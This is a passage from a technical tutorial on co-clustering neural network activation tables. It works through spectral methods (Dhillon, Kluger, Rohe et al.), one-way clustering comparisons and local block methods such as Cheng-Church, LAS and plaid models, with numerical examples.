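The checkerboard from the first section, with its two groups of units and three groups of inputs, shows what happens when it does not. Two of its units have rows of (7, 7, 2, 2, 5, 5), and the other two have rows of (1, 1, 8, 8, 4, 4). The second singular pair places the two kinds of unit at 0.093 and −0.100, and the three kinds of input at 0.125, −0.111 and 0.013. If we ask for two groups, the method puts the last two inputs with the first two, although they excite both kinds of unit about equally. Asking for three groups does not help much, because step 3 then requires another vector. This table has only two nonzero singular values, so that vector is arbitrary.

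The pairing of rows with columns can also fail outright. The scikit-learn manual page for *SpectralCoclustering*, a Python version of Dhillon's method, includes an example with six rows, two columns and two groups. In the printed result, one group contains the rows (2, 1) and (1, 0) and no columns. Working through the steps by hand shows why. The first column has a coordinate of about 0.20. The row (1, 0) is nonzero only in that column, so its coordinate is 0.20 divided by $\sigma_2$, which is only 0.28 here, giving 0.73. The row (2, 1) has a coordinate of 0.32. K-means groups these two rows because they lie far to one side, and leaves the first column with the rest.

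The normalised cut of that result is 1.06. Pairing the first column with the first three rows would lower it to 0.85. K-means minimises distances between points rather than the cut itself, so when the structure is weak it can give a noticeably worse cut than a split found by hand. The normalised cut of the software's output is therefore worth computing.

### Kluger's method for checkerboards

*Spectral biclustering* drops the one-to-one pairing. Kluger and colleagues, in *Spectral Biclustering of Microarray Data*, model each entry of the table as a product of three factors, plus noise:

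$$A_{ij} \approx E_{ij} \, \rho_i \, \chi_j$$

In a network, $\rho_i$ is how active unit $i$ tends to be across inputs, $\chi_j$ is how much input $j$ tends to excite units in general, and $E_{ij}$ is a checkerboard pattern that is constant within each block. The method tries to remove $\rho$ and $\chi$ and recover the blocks of $E$.

Singular vectors can reveal the groups in a checkerboard table. If a vector has one value for every vehicle photograph and another for every dog photograph, multiplying a perfect checkerboard by it gives a vector that is constant within each group of units. Multiplying that result by the transpose gives a vector that is again constant within each group of inputs. Some pairs of singular vectors must therefore be step-shaped, with steps that mark the groups.

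The three rescalings in the scikit-learn code come from Kluger and colleagues, who apply one of them before computing the vectors.

*Independent rescaling* gives the same $A_n$ that Dhillon uses, and the first singular pair again carries no information, so the method discards it. The two methods differ only in the steps after this.

*Bistochastization* repeats that step until the totals even out, and it also leaves a first pair of singular vectors to discard. A solution is certain to exist if every entry is positive, but activation tables often contain many zeros. Suppose one unit responds at 1 to a taxi and a bus, and another responds at 1 to the bus only. For the totals to match, the first unit's response to the bus would have to be zero. No rescaling can make that response exactly zero, and each round of the procedure shrinks it further even though it is real.

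*Log interactions* start from the logarithms $L_{ij} = \log A_{ij}$ and remove the averages:

$$K_{ij} = L_{ij} - L_{i\cdot} - L_{\cdot j} + L_{\cdot\cdot}$$

Here $L_{i\cdot}$ is the average of row $i$, $L_{\cdot j}$ is the average of column $j$, and $L_{\cdot\cdot}$ is the average of the whole table. Two units get the same row if one is always twice as active as the other. In the five-unit example, the entries for the first four units become 0.69 or −0.69, and the always-active unit gets a row of zeros, so it no longer dilutes the others. There is no uninformative pair to discard. Zeros in the original data are again a problem because they have no logarithm.

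The next step is to choose which singular vectors to use. On synthetic data, the vectors that separated the groups usually had the largest singular values. In a few cases the useful vector had a small singular value, typically when blocks differed from each other by less than the spread within a block. Kluger and colleagues therefore sort the entries of each of the six leading vectors, fit a step function to each sorted list by trying every possible set of cuts, and keep the vectors with the best fit. With 1,000 units, there are 999 possible cuts for two groups and 498,501 possible pairs of cuts for three. They then project the data onto the best two or three vectors and cluster it with k-means or another algorithm.

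Units and inputs are grouped separately, so their numbers of groups can differ. On the checkerboard above, the unit vector correctly has two steps and the input vector three. On the five-unit table, if an analyst asks for three groups of units and two of inputs, the always-active unit gets its own group. But she has to know to ask for three, and choosing the numbers of groups is a separate problem.

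The values in a vector also rank the members of a group. A unit whose value is near the edge of its step is a weaker member than one whose value is near the middle. Keeping only the group labels loses this useful information.

On samples from patients with three types of lymphoma, sorting the second vector after bistochastization ordered the patients by disease, and independent rescaling did the same with one exception. Kluger and colleagues also report an advantage over Dhillon's method on synthetic data, but they generated those data from their own three-factor model, so the advantage is expected.

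### Large tables and random starts

A full singular value decomposition of a large table is slow, but both methods need only a few leading pairs of singular vectors. Algorithms that find these pairs mainly multiply the table by vectors, and each product takes one multiplication per nonzero entry. If most units are silent on most inputs, storing the table in a sparse format saves time and memory.

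Even a dense table need not fit in memory. With 4,096 units and a million inputs, the table has 4.1 billion entries and takes up about 16 gigabytes at four bytes each. But the unit vectors are also the eigenvectors of

$$A_n A_n^T = D_1^{-1/2} \left( \sum_j \frac{a_j a_j^T}{c_j} \right) D_1^{-1/2}$$

where $a_j$ is the column for input $j$. This matrix is only 4,096 by 4,096, and an analyst can build it up one input at a time while the network runs. A second pass gives each input its coordinate, using the averaging rule from earlier.

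A lopsided table also affects the k-means step at the end of Dhillon's method. With these numbers, more than 99.5% of the points are inputs, so the inputs largely determine where the centres go, and k-means assigns each unit to the nearest one.

For Dhillon's method, scikit-learn computes the singular vectors with a randomised algorithm by default, which may be faster on large matrices. It also offers ARPACK, which is more accurate. It runs k-means from ten random starts and keeps the best result. A "mini-batch" option is faster but may give different groups, because it runs only the most promising start. Setting `random_state` to a fixed number makes a run repeatable but does not make the grouping stable. In the five-unit example, a fixed seed would put the fifth unit in the same group every time, but its placement would still be due to chance.

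Scikit-learn implements Kluger's method as a separate class, `SpectralBiclustering`. According to its documentation, the user can give one number of groups or separate numbers for rows and columns. The class checks six singular vectors and keeps three, as in the original paper. The default rescaling is bistochastic because that also works on sparse tables. Both classes look for three groups by default, so a result with exactly three groups may reflect that setting more than the network's structure.

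The current scikit-learn series, 1.9, dates from June 2026, according to scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026). The download tracker pepy.tech's *scikit-learn* lists 1.9.1, from 10 September 2026, as the latest release. Many people still use older versions, and 1.6.1 made up 18% of downloads in the quarter the tracker covers.

### When the method recovers the right groups

These steps don't guarantee that the groups are correct, or define what "correct" means. *Co-clustering for directed graphs* (Rohe, Qin and Yu, 2015) supplies a definition by assuming a model of how the table was generated. In this *stochastic co-blockmodel*, every row belongs to one hidden row group and every column to one hidden column group. Each entry is 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 depends only on the entry's row group and column group. Given the groups, all entries are independent. A "degree-corrected" version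 also gives each row and column its own overall level of activity, much like $\rho_i$ and $\chi_j$ in Kluger's model. An algorithm succeeds if it recovers the hidden groups from the table alone.

They prove their results for an algorithm of their own, DI-SIM, which differs from Dhillon's in four ways:

- It adds a constant $\tau$ to every row and column total before rescaling. The default is the average row total.
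- It keeps as many singular pairs as there are row groups or column groups, whichever is fewer, and includes the first pair. For ten groups of each, that is ten pairs, where Dhillon keeps four.
- It scales each node's list of coordinates to length 1.
- It clusters rows and columns separately, so their numbers of groups can differ.

The simplest case has $K$ groups of rows and $K$ groups of columns, all of equal size, with $N$ rows and $N$ columns in total. An entry is 1 with probability $p + r$ in a matched pair of groups and $r$ elsewhere. If $p$ and $r$ stay fixed, the proportion of misplaced nodes shrinks at least as fast as

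$$\frac{K^2 \log N}{N}$$

More data improves the clustering, but adding groups quickly makes it worse. The proportion goes to zero as long as the number of groups $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{N/\log N}$. For 10,000 rows and columns, that expression is about 33, but 33 is not a threshold because the result leaves out a constant factor.

The same case gives a formula for the smallest singular value that matters, $\lambda_K = 1/(Kr/p + 1)$. The entries of the 4 by 4 table are in the ratio 4 to 1, so $r/p = 1/3$, and with $K = 2$ the formula gives 0.6, as before. With ten groups and the same contrast, it gives 0.23. A low singular value can therefore come from many clear groups as well as from a few blurry ones.

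For the degree-corrected model, Rohe and colleagues bound the share of misplaced rows, with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, by

$$c \, \frac{K \ln\left(4(N_r + N_c)/\epsilon\right)}{N_r \, \lambda_K^2 \, m^2 \, (\delta + \tau)}$$

Here $N_r$ and $N_c$ are the numbers of rows and columns, $\delta$ is the smallest expected row or column total, and $c$ is a constant. The bound holds only when $\delta + \tau$ exceeds a multiple of the logarithm of the table's size. The quantity $m$ measures the weight of the least prominent row in the ideal singular vectors. Halving $\lambda_K$ quadruples the bound.

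The constant $\tau$ reduces the influence of nodes with very small totals. If a unit fires at 1 on a single photograph that excites no other unit, the two form a set with a normalised cut of zero. Their entry in $A_n$ is $1/\sqrt{1 \times 1} = 1$, as large as a singular value can get, so the first useful vector in Dhillon's method would describe only this pair. With $\tau = 10$ the entry becomes 1/11, and the vector can describe a larger group. Raising $\tau$ also shrinks $\lambda_K$, so it should not be raised without limit. Rohe and colleagues show that leaving the least prominent rows out of the k-means step gives a much better bound for the rest, which is a reasonable argument for not assigning every unit to a group.

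Unequal numbers of groups also make the larger set harder to separate. With three groups of units and eight of inputs, only three dimensions are useful for separating the eight input groups, and the bound for the inputs gets worse. Separate clustering also means that unit group 1 has no particular connection with input group 1, so the analyst has to compare block averages to see which groups go together. When Rohe and colleagues applied the method to the wiring of neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, they ran k-means once on the rows and columns together to keep the two sets of groups comparable. The rows were neurons as senders of connections, and the columns were neurons as receivers. Ten of the 25 neurons in one sending group were not in the matching receiving group.

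Activation matrices fit the model only loosely. Their entries are rarely zeros and ones, and a unit that responds to both cats and cars has no single correct group. The independence assumption probably fails worst, because units in a layer share the same incoming signals and neighbouring patches of a photograph overlap, so ten thousand patches from a hundred photographs provide much less evidence than the $N$ in the formula implies.

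## How the result differs from clustering neurons alone

An analyst who only wants groups of units can cluster the rows of the activation matrix alone, and on many matrices this gives almost the same groups as co-clustering. The results differ most when some units activate together on a small fraction of the inputs and have unrelated activations on the rest.

### Three procedures on one table

The toy table from the first section, with its three vehicles and two dogs, is small enough to check by hand.

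The first procedure correlates every pair of rows over all five photographs. The wheel and window units correlate at 0.94, the snout and floppy ear units at 0.96, and the wheel and snout units at −0.99. Grouping by these correlations gives a vehicle pair and a dog pair. The curve unit's correlations with the other four units lie between −0.33 and 0.34, and it is grouped with the dog pair if the analyst asks for exactly two groups.

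The second procedure also groups the photographs, in a separate run, and then reorders the rows and columns of a heat map. Two bright patches appear, but the analyst has to match unit groups with input groups by eye. This is easy with four patches but hard with the 4,000 patches that 50 unit groups and 80 input groups produce.

The third procedure, spectral co-clustering, groups the wheel and window units with the vehicles and the snout and ear units with the dogs. It also puts the curve unit with the vehicles, because that unit's coordinate is almost exactly zero, which is closer to the vehicles than to the dogs.

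The curve unit moved to the group with the vehicles because of the measure of similarity, not the joint clustering. Clustering the units alone, with the measure in the next section, also puts it in that group.

### The same unit coordinates from a one-way method

Define the similarity of two units as

$$W_{ii'} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ij} A_{i'j}}{c_j}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad W = A D_2^{-1} A^T$$

where $c_j$ is the total of column $j$, as before. Now draw a graph whose nodes are the units only, with $W$ as the edge weights, and relax its normalised cut in the usual way. Three lines show what comes out:

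$$\begin{aligned} W\mathbf{1} &= A D_2^{-1} A^T \mathbf{1} = A\mathbf{1} = D_1\mathbf{1} \\ D_1^{-1/2} W D_1^{-1/2} &= A_n A_n^T \\ A_n A_n^T u = \sigma^2 u \;&\Rightarrow\; (D_1 - W)x = (1-\sigma^2) D_1 x, \quad x = D_1^{-1/2}u \end{aligned}$$

In the first line, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones and $A^T\mathbf{1}$ is the list of column totals. Dividing each total by itself gives one, so $W$ has the same row totals as $A$. The cut on $W$ therefore uses the same $D_1$ as the cut on the two-way graph, which gives the second line. In the third line, the left side defines the left singular vectors of $A_n$, and the right side is the equation to solve for the relaxed cut on $W$. So the unit coordinates $x$ are the same ones that Dhillon's method computes.

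On the 4 by 4 table from the last section, $W$ is 3.4 within each pair of matching units and 1.6 between pairs. Separating the two pairs cuts four edges of weight 1.6, and each side has a volume of 20, so the normalised cut is 6.4/20 + 6.4/20 = 0.64. This equals $1 - 0.6^2$, whereas the two-way cut was $1 - 0.6$, but the units have the same positions in both cases.

Van Dam, Dekker and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence analysis, spectral clustering and graph embedding*, call this equivalence "poorly-known" and work it out for species-by-site tables. It also appears in economics, where Mealy, Farmer and Teytelboym (2019), in *Interpreting economic complexity*, showed that an index ranking countries by the products they export amounts to spectral clustering of a similarity graph into two parts.

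Using a two-sided graph can also save memory. *Ultra-Scalable Spectral Clustering and Ensemble Clustering* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) links each data point to a few representatives from a small set, then solves the problem on the smaller side of the graph. A full similarity table for a million points would take about 7,450 gigabytes, but this method handles ten million points on a PC with 64 gigabytes. The 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the last section relies on the same shortcut.

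Part of what co-clustering adds comes from dividing by $c_j$. This step doesn't require grouping the inputs, since one can compute $W$ and cluster only the units. If a high-contrast photograph doubles every unit's response, its contribution to a plain sum of products quadruples, but its contribution to $W$ only doubles. Correlation rescales each unit but doesn't make this correction for inputs.

Running k-means on units and inputs together can also change the unit groups, but when there are far more inputs than units, this is as likely to hurt as to help. Running k-means on the unit coordinates alone avoids the problem.

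The real gain from co-clustering is the paired input groups, but these are also easy to get after clustering the units alone. Dhillon observed that a grouping of words induces a grouping of documents, in which each document goes to the word group with which it has the largest total weight. The same rule can assign inputs to groups of units. The taxi has a total weight of 15 with the wheel and window units and 1 with the snout and ear units, so it goes with the wheel and window units. If the groups differ a lot in size, averages are safer than totals, since a large group can have the largest total just because it has more units. Dhillon considered alternating this rule between words and documents as an algorithm in its own right, but rejected it because it typically gives very unequal clusters.

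### Units that act together on only a few inputs

Suppose there are 100 inputs and eight units that either fire or don't. All eight fire together on 10 of the inputs. Each unit also fires on 30 of the other 90, chosen independently of the other units, so it fires on 40 inputs in total.

Any two of these units fire together on the 10 shared inputs and, by chance, on about $90 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = 10$ more. That makes 20, where two unrelated units would have about $100 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 16$ in common. The correlation is

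$$\frac{0.20 - 0.4^2}{0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 0.17$$

This correlation is weak, but the eight units fire together far more often than chance would predict. Eight unrelated units with the same firing rate would all fire on only $100 \times 0.4^8 \approx 0.07$ inputs on average, and these eight all fire on 10. A measure that compares two units at a time can't detect this eight-way coincidence. Mutual information has the same limitation, even though it also picks up nonlinear relations. Knowing whether one unit fires gives about 0.02 bits of information about another, out of a possible 0.97.

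Suppose these eight units belong to a layer of 200, and the other 192 each fire on 40 inputs picked at random. With only 100 inputs, the correlations of unrelated pairs vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. About 17 of the 28 pairs within the group share at least 20 inputs, which means a correlation of about 0.17 or more, but so do about 1,440 of the 19,872 other pairs. Raising the correlation threshold removes pairs within the group as well as unrelated ones.

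Spectral co-clustering also fails here, as the equivalence above suggests. After rescaling, the group contributes a singular value of about 0.10, while a standard estimate for random tables puts the largest singular value from unrelated firing at about 0.21, so the leading singular vectors would mostly describe noise. Clustering the inputs along with the neurons doesn't recover the group, because all these methods average over 90 inputs on which the group does nothing.

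A search for local blocks can ignore those 90, and the block is distinctive enough to find. Among 200 unrelated units, luck alone would produce about three blocks of eight units by seven inputs, but a block of eight by ten would turn up only about once in 30 million tables. (Those odds assume independent units, which real layers don't have, and a heuristic search may still miss the block.)

More data can let one-way clustering find the group too, if the shared inputs are not too rare. With 10,000 inputs in the same proportions, the correlation is still 0.17 but the scatter shrinks to 0.01, so one-way clustering should work. But if each unit fires on 500 of 10,000 inputs and all eight share just ten, the correlation is 0.019, less than two standard deviations above zero, even though by chance all eight would fire together on only about 0.0000004 inputs. Layers in which most units are silent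 on most images are closer to this second case, so correlations may not reveal a small group even in a large collection of photographs.

### What published one-way methods keep about the inputs

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) investigated whether networks trained from different random starts learn the same features. They trained four copies of an image network and correlated the activations of units over the whole ImageNet validation set, both within a network and between two networks. They used correlation because it is unaffected by scale, and average activations within a layer differed by a factor of ten to a hundred. They connected units whose correlation exceeded a threshold and applied spectral clustering to the resulting graph, with 40 clusters in the first layer and 100 in each of the next four.

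Some of the clusters are easy to interpret. One in the second layer contains four units from the first network and three from the second, all responding to green objects. One-to-one matching would have missed this group, since four units can't each have their own partner among three. In the fourth layer, 92% of the first network's units had no single counterpart with a correlation above 0.5.

This analysis uses the inputs only to compute correlations. Li and colleagues found the green objects afterwards, by looking at the image patches that excite each unit most. One of their examples used a threshold of 0.2, which would exclude the average pair in the eight-unit group. They also checked their one-to-one matches against mutual information, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. That supports correlation as a measure for pairs, but it doesn't test it for groups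 that appear on only a few inputs, because mutual information also averages over all the inputs.

In *TreeView*, Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues (2016) first group a layer's neurons by their activations over the training set. They then cluster the inputs separately for each neuron group, so each input gets one label per group. A yellow taxi could be clustered with vans for one neuron group and with lemons for another, which a single grouping of the inputs can't express. They use these labels to train a decision tree that imitates the network. On a small dataset of 2,310 image regions, each described by 19 numbers, the network reached 96% accuracy and the tree 94%.

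The order of the steps is a limitation, though, because the neuron groups are final before any input has a label. If the first step misses a group, clustering the inputs can't recover it. The agreement in accuracy also doesn't show that the neuron groups are right, since many different groupings might support a good decision tree.

Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, clusters only the hidden units, not individual inputs. Each unit is described by its correlation with every input dimension and every output dimension. For 14 by 14 images of handwritten digits, these dimensions are 196 pixels and ten digit labels. Ward's method then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. This produces a tree that gives a grouping of the units for every possible number of clusters.

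At the level of four clusters, one cluster correlates with dark pixels in the shape of a 6 and light pixels in the shape of a 7, and it pushes the output towards "6" and away from "7". A list of photographs would not include the direction of this effect. In a second network, which predicts vegetable prices, three clusters had similar relations to the outputs but used different months of the input, so grouping by outputs alone could have merged them.

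Watanabe also flips the signs of some units so that two units with exactly opposite correlations count as having the same role. A unit that turns on for every 6 and one that turns off for every 6 can then share a cluster, whereas co-clustering raw activations would put them in different blocks. Correlations with pixels make sense for digits that fill the same frame, but they would show little for ordinary photographs, where a dog's ear can be anywhere. The tree doesn't determine how many clusters to use, and Watanabe says there is no way to tell which criterion gives the best clustering.

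*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to finding blocks. For each neuron, it takes the 50 image patches that activate the neuron most and splits them into groups of patches that the network represents similarly. It then clusters these patch groups across neurons. Neurons with patch groups in the same cluster form a neuron group, whose "concept" is the union of those patches. A neuron that responds to cats and cars can join a cat group through some of its patches and a car group through others. Each resulting group pairs a set of neurons with a set of inputs, and groups can overlap, but the method never clusters the activation matrix as a whole.

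However, the method doesn't cover the whole layer. It starts from the output for one class and, for each neuron under study, keeps only the neurons in the previous layer with the highest attribution scores (16 by default). It also uses only the strongest responses. NeurFlow could find the group in the eight-unit example if the ten shared inputs were among each unit's top 50 patches, but not if the units responded to them only moderately.

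Cao and colleagues tested the selected neurons by masking them. In one late layer of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), this cut accuracy to almost zero, while masking the same number of random neurons had little effect. This is good evidence that the method selects important neurons, but weaker evidence for the grouping, since masking important neurons should reduce accuracy more than masking random ones however they are grouped. A second experiment, on ResNet50, tested the groups more directly. Among the neurons that contribute to the class "bee", they found groups for pink petals and for green backgrounds. Many photographs that the network had wrongly labelled "bee" activated these groups strongly, and masking the groups removed the "bee" prediction. The images whose "bee" score fell most contained the feature that matched the masked group.

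### When to cluster the units alone

The most systematic comparison comes from genetics. In *A comprehensive evaluation of module detection methods for gene expression data*, Saelens, Cannoodt and Saeys (2018) ran 42 methods on nine datasets and compared the resulting gene groups with groups derived from known regulatory networks. They tuned each method's settings on one dataset and scored it on another. The nine biclustering methods did not outperform one-way clustering overall. This surprised the researchers because, in theory, biclustering should benefit from finding local patterns and overlaps. The best methods split the table into a sum of overlapping components, and were mostly versions of independent component analysis.

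Clustering was better at grouping genes that belong to one group, while biclustering slightly favoured genes that belong to several. Some biclustering methods were competitive with clustering on human or simulated data. The scores covered only the genes, so they didn't reward biclustering methods for identifying the right samples, which is often the reason to use them. Whether the ranking carries over to neural networks is an open question, but it is a reason to require evidence that the more complicated method works better.

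One-way clustering is the better choice when the question is only about the units, as it was for Li and colleagues. It also suits units that behave consistently across a large and varied set of inputs, because every input adds evidence about the same groups. Correlations can be computed from negative entries, so the table needs no conversion. The analyst also has fewer settings to choose, because she doesn't have to set a number of input groups.

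Someone who has clustered only the neurons can later find what drives a group by scaling the units and sorting the inputs by the group's average activation. In the eight-unit example, the hard part is finding the units. Once they are known, the ten shared inputs rank at the top, because all eight units fire on each of them, compared with an average of 2.7 on the other inputs.

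## Methods for overlapping, local and graded blocks

A unit that responds to both cats and cars belongs with two groups of inputs, but a strict partition has to put it in one. Here is an invented table with such a unit:

| Unit | Cat | Kitten | Cat on a car | Car | Van |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisker | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Headlight | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

A checkerboard method can handle the shared unit by giving it a group of its own. This works for two kinds of input, but ten kinds form 45 possible pairs, so units that each respond to two kinds could need 45 extra groups, most of them nearly empty.

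Other units fit no group. In *Plaid Models for Gene Expression Data*, Lazzeroni and Owen (2002) fitted overlapping blocks to a table of yeast gene expression and found that 733 of its 2,467 genes fell in two or more blocks, while 703 fell in none. Fewer than 1% of the table's cells were in more than one block. Two blocks can share a unit without sharing a cell if they cover its responses to different inputs. In the table above, a cat block and a car block would share the middle unit but only one of its cells, the response to the cat on a car.

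### Units that rise and fall together

Cheng and Church looked for blocks whose rows move in parallel. Their score, the *mean squared residue*, is

$$\mathrm{MSR}(I,J) = \frac{1}{|I||J|} \sum_{i \in I,\, j \in J} (a_{ij} - a_{iJ} - a_{Ij} + a_{IJ})^2$$

where $a_{iJ}$ is the mean of row $i$ within the block, $a_{Ij}$ is the mean of column $j$ within the block, and $a_{IJ}$ is the mean of the whole block. The part in brackets is what remains of an entry after we account for how active its unit is and how exciting its input is.

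Two units with responses (1, 2, 4) and (3, 4, 6) form a block with row means 7/3 and 13/3, column means 2, 3 and 5, and an overall mean of 10/3. The residue of the first entry is 1 − 7/3 − 2 + 10/3 = 0. The other five residues are also 0 because the second unit's response is always 2 higher than the first's, so the block has a perfect score of 0.

If the second unit instead responds twice as strongly as the first, at (2, 4, 8), the score is about 0.39. Taking logarithms first, as Cheng and Church did, turns the doubling into a constant shift and brings the score back to 0. But as with Kluger's log rescaling, this fails for the zeros in an activation table, because zero has no logarithm.

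The zeros cause a worse problem in the score itself. In an all-zero block, every entry and every mean is 0, so the block gets a score of 0, the best possible, even though its units are all inactive.

The search works by deletion:

1. Start with the whole table and choose a maximum score, $\delta$.
2. Compute the average squared residue of each row and each column. Remove the worst row or column and recompute. Stop when the block's score is at most $\delta$. (On large tables, a faster version first removes many bad rows at once.)
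3. Add back any row or column whose average squared residue is no higher than the block's score. Also add rows that are mirror images of the pattern, falling where the others rise.
4. Record the block, replace its cells with random numbers so that the next run will not find it again, and return to step 2.

Suppose there are six units and six inputs. Units 1 and 2 respond to inputs 1 and 2 with a value of 9, and every other entry is 0. The whole table has a score of 4. The average squared residue is 8 for each responding unit and 2 for each silent one, so the algorithm removes a responding unit first. (Inputs 1 and 2 tie with it at 8, and starting with them leads to a similar result.) The other responding unit now has an average squared residue of 11.5, so the algorithm removes it next. This leaves four silent units and six inputs, with a score of 0.

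Once random numbers cover those cells, a later run can find the two responding units. But a real layer may contain many empty blocks, and each one takes up a run. The yeast data had a milder form of this problem. The first block that Cheng and Church found was nearly flat, and they say the algorithm has to find and mask such blocks before more interesting ones can emerge. They also suggest checking how much the entries vary along each row, but this identifies empty blocks only after the search has returned them.

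The threshold $\delta$ also has to be chosen separately for each table, because multiplying a table by 10 multiplies every score by 100. Small blocks pass the threshold easily. When Cheng and Church drew random blocks from the yeast table, 15.5% of those with three genes and six conditions scored below their threshold of 300, compared with fewer than one in a million of those with 30 genes and six conditions.

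### Searching for strong blocks one at a time

If the aim is to find units that respond strongly together, we can search for blocks with a high average. Shabalin, Weigman and colleagues (2009), in *Finding large average submatrices in high dimensional data*, do this with a method called LAS, for "large average submatrix". They assume that each block adds a constant to its own cells, and that the rest is independent noise with a normal distribution:

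$$A_{ij} = \sum_{b} \alpha_b \, \mathbf{1}[i \in I_b,\ j \in J_b] + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

A cell in two blocks gets both constants. To find a block of $k$ units and $l$ inputs, LAS goes back and forth between rows and columns:

1. Pick $l$ inputs at random.
2. Keep the $k$ units with the largest totals over those inputs.
3. Keep the $l$ inputs with the largest totals over those units.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

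We can try this on the table of cats and cars with $k = l = 2$. If we start from the kitten and the van, the row totals are 4, 3 and 2, so we keep the whisker and shared units. Their largest column totals are 12 for the cat and 11 for the cat on a car. Another round changes nothing, so we stop with a block whose average is 5.75. If we start from the car and the van instead, we get a block with the shared and headlight units as rows, the car and the cat on a car as columns, and an average of 4.5. The shared unit is in both blocks.

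Both are *local optima*, meaning that changing only the units or only the inputs can't improve them. A large table has too many local optima to check them all. *Energy Landscape for large average submatrix detection problems in Gaussian random matrices* (Bhamidi, Dey and Nobel, 2012) shows that the expected number of $k$ by $k$ local optima in an $n$ by $n$ table of pure noise grows like $n^k/(\log n)^{(k-1)/2}$. LAS therefore runs the search from 1,000 random starts and keeps the best block.

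To compare blocks of different sizes, LAS uses the score

$$S = -\log \Phi(-\tau\sqrt{kl}) - \log\left[\binom{m}{k}\binom{n}{l}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the block's average, the table has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term grows with the block's average and its number of cells. The second is a penalty for the number of blocks of that size in the table, since even pure noise contains some with high averages, as *On the maximal size of Large-Average and ANOVA-fit Submatrices* (2010) confirmed with the same search. LAS starts with a random size and then adjusts $k$ and $l$ to raise the score.

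After finding a block, LAS subtracts the block's average from its cells and searches again. A cell that also belongs to a second block can keep part of its value, whereas Cheng and Church's method replaces the whole value with a random number. But the subtraction is only right if the block adds the same amount to every cell. In the example, subtracting 5.75 changes the shared unit's response to the cat on a car from 5 to −0.75, even though part of that response was to the car.

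Sparse activations violate the LAS score's assumption of normal noise. The last section described eight units that each fire on 500 of 10,000 inputs and have only ten in common. Suppose they are in a layer of 200 units with the same firing rate. Each active entry then has a z-score of 4.36, and the block of eight units by ten inputs scores 656. But a block of any single unit and its 500 active inputs scores about 2,770, so LAS would rank 200 uninformative one-row blocks above the informative block of eight units.

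Shabalin and colleagues warn that outliers can produce highly significant blocks with very few rows or columns. To counter this, they replace each entry $x$ with $\mathrm{sign}(x)\log(1 + |x|)$, which lowers the active entries here to 1.68. The block of eight then scores about 8, and the single unit scores far below zero. The transformation is therefore necessary on sparse tables, although the search can still miss the best-scoring block if none of the random starts leads to it.

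Shabalin and colleagues hid one block in each of 440 simulated tables of noise, and LAS found a block that scored at least as high in all but three. With 10,000 starts instead of 1,000, it never failed. These tables followed the model that LAS assumes, so the results give little evidence of how it would perform on a network's activations. On breast cancer data, the first six LAS blocks scored higher than any of the 100,000 or so blocks made by clustering the rows and columns separately, but that comparison used LAS's own score, which the other methods were not designed to maximise. In a fairer test, which compared the blocks with known types of tumour, the best match for one type contained 27 of its 32 samples and no others.

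### The plaid model

Lazzeroni and Owen's *plaid model* also adds up blocks, which they call layers, but lets the strength vary within each one:

$$A_{ij} \approx \mu_0 + \sum_{b} (\mu_b + \alpha_{ib} + \beta_{jb})\, \rho_{ib}\, \kappa_{jb}$$

Here $\mu_0$ is a background level. The indicator $\rho_{ib}$ is 1 if unit $i$ belongs to layer $b$ and 0 if not, and $\kappa_{jb}$ is the same for input $j$. The parameter $\mu_b$ is the layer's average strength, and $\alpha_{ib}$ and $\beta_{jb}$ allow for stronger and weaker members. A unit can belong to several layers or to none. Fitting minimises the sum of squared errors.

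The algorithm fits one layer at a time to the residuals $Z_{ij}$, which are what the earlier layers leave unexplained. It takes its starting memberships from the leading singular vectors of $Z$, then alternates between estimating strengths and updating memberships. With $\theta_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j$ for the current layer, the update for a unit is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\sum_j \theta_{ij}\, \kappa_j\, Z_{ij}}{\sum_j \theta_{ij}^2\, \kappa_j^2}$$

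This is close to 1 if the unit's residuals follow the layer's pattern, and close to 0 if they are unrelated to it. The algorithm moves memberships gradually towards 0 or 1, because rounding them immediately could fix poor initial values in place. It can also drop a unit if the layer explains too little of its activity. It then runs the same search on shuffled copies of the residuals and keeps the new layer only if it is larger than any layer found in those copies.

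Minimising squared error favours large blocks, even when they are faint. A block of 100 units by 100 inputs with an average of 0.2 reduces the sum of squares by 10,000 × 0.2² = 400, while a block of two units by two inputs with an average of 9 reduces it by only 4 × 9² = 324. LAS avoids this by penalising size.

Shabalin and colleagues saw the difference when they asked each method for 60 blocks from the breast cancer table. They used a version of plaid with constant layers to make it as similar to LAS as possible. The average plaid block contained 5,130 of 13,666 genes and 49 of 117 samples. The "effective number" of blocks, which counts identical copies as one, was 6.4 for plaid, 48.6 for LAS and 60 for Cheng and Church's method. Cheng and Church's figure is high partly because their method replaces each block it finds with random numbers, which makes it unlikely that two blocks share a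 cell. At the software's default threshold of 0.5, the first block from their method took in most of the table, so Shabalin and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.1.

A few very large responses can also dominate the squared error and take up a layer of their own, much as the brightness unit dominated the distances in the section on building the table. When Lazzeroni and Owen analyzed a table of foods and nutrients without scaling it, the first layer contained only the calorie column, which varied most. They also warn that small changes to the data can change many memberships or none. They reported only features found in more than one analysis, which is a good rule for network data too.

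### Groups from a probability model

A *latent block model* extends the stochastic co-blockmodel from the section on spectral methods to entries other than zeros and ones. For activations, each pairing of a hidden unit group with a hidden input group could have a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. If $z_i$ is the group of unit $i$ and $w_j$ is the group of input $j$, the objective is to maximise

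$$\sum_i \log \pi_{z_i} + \sum_j \log \omega_{w_j} + \sum_{i,j} \log f(A_{ij};\, \theta_{z_i w_j})$$

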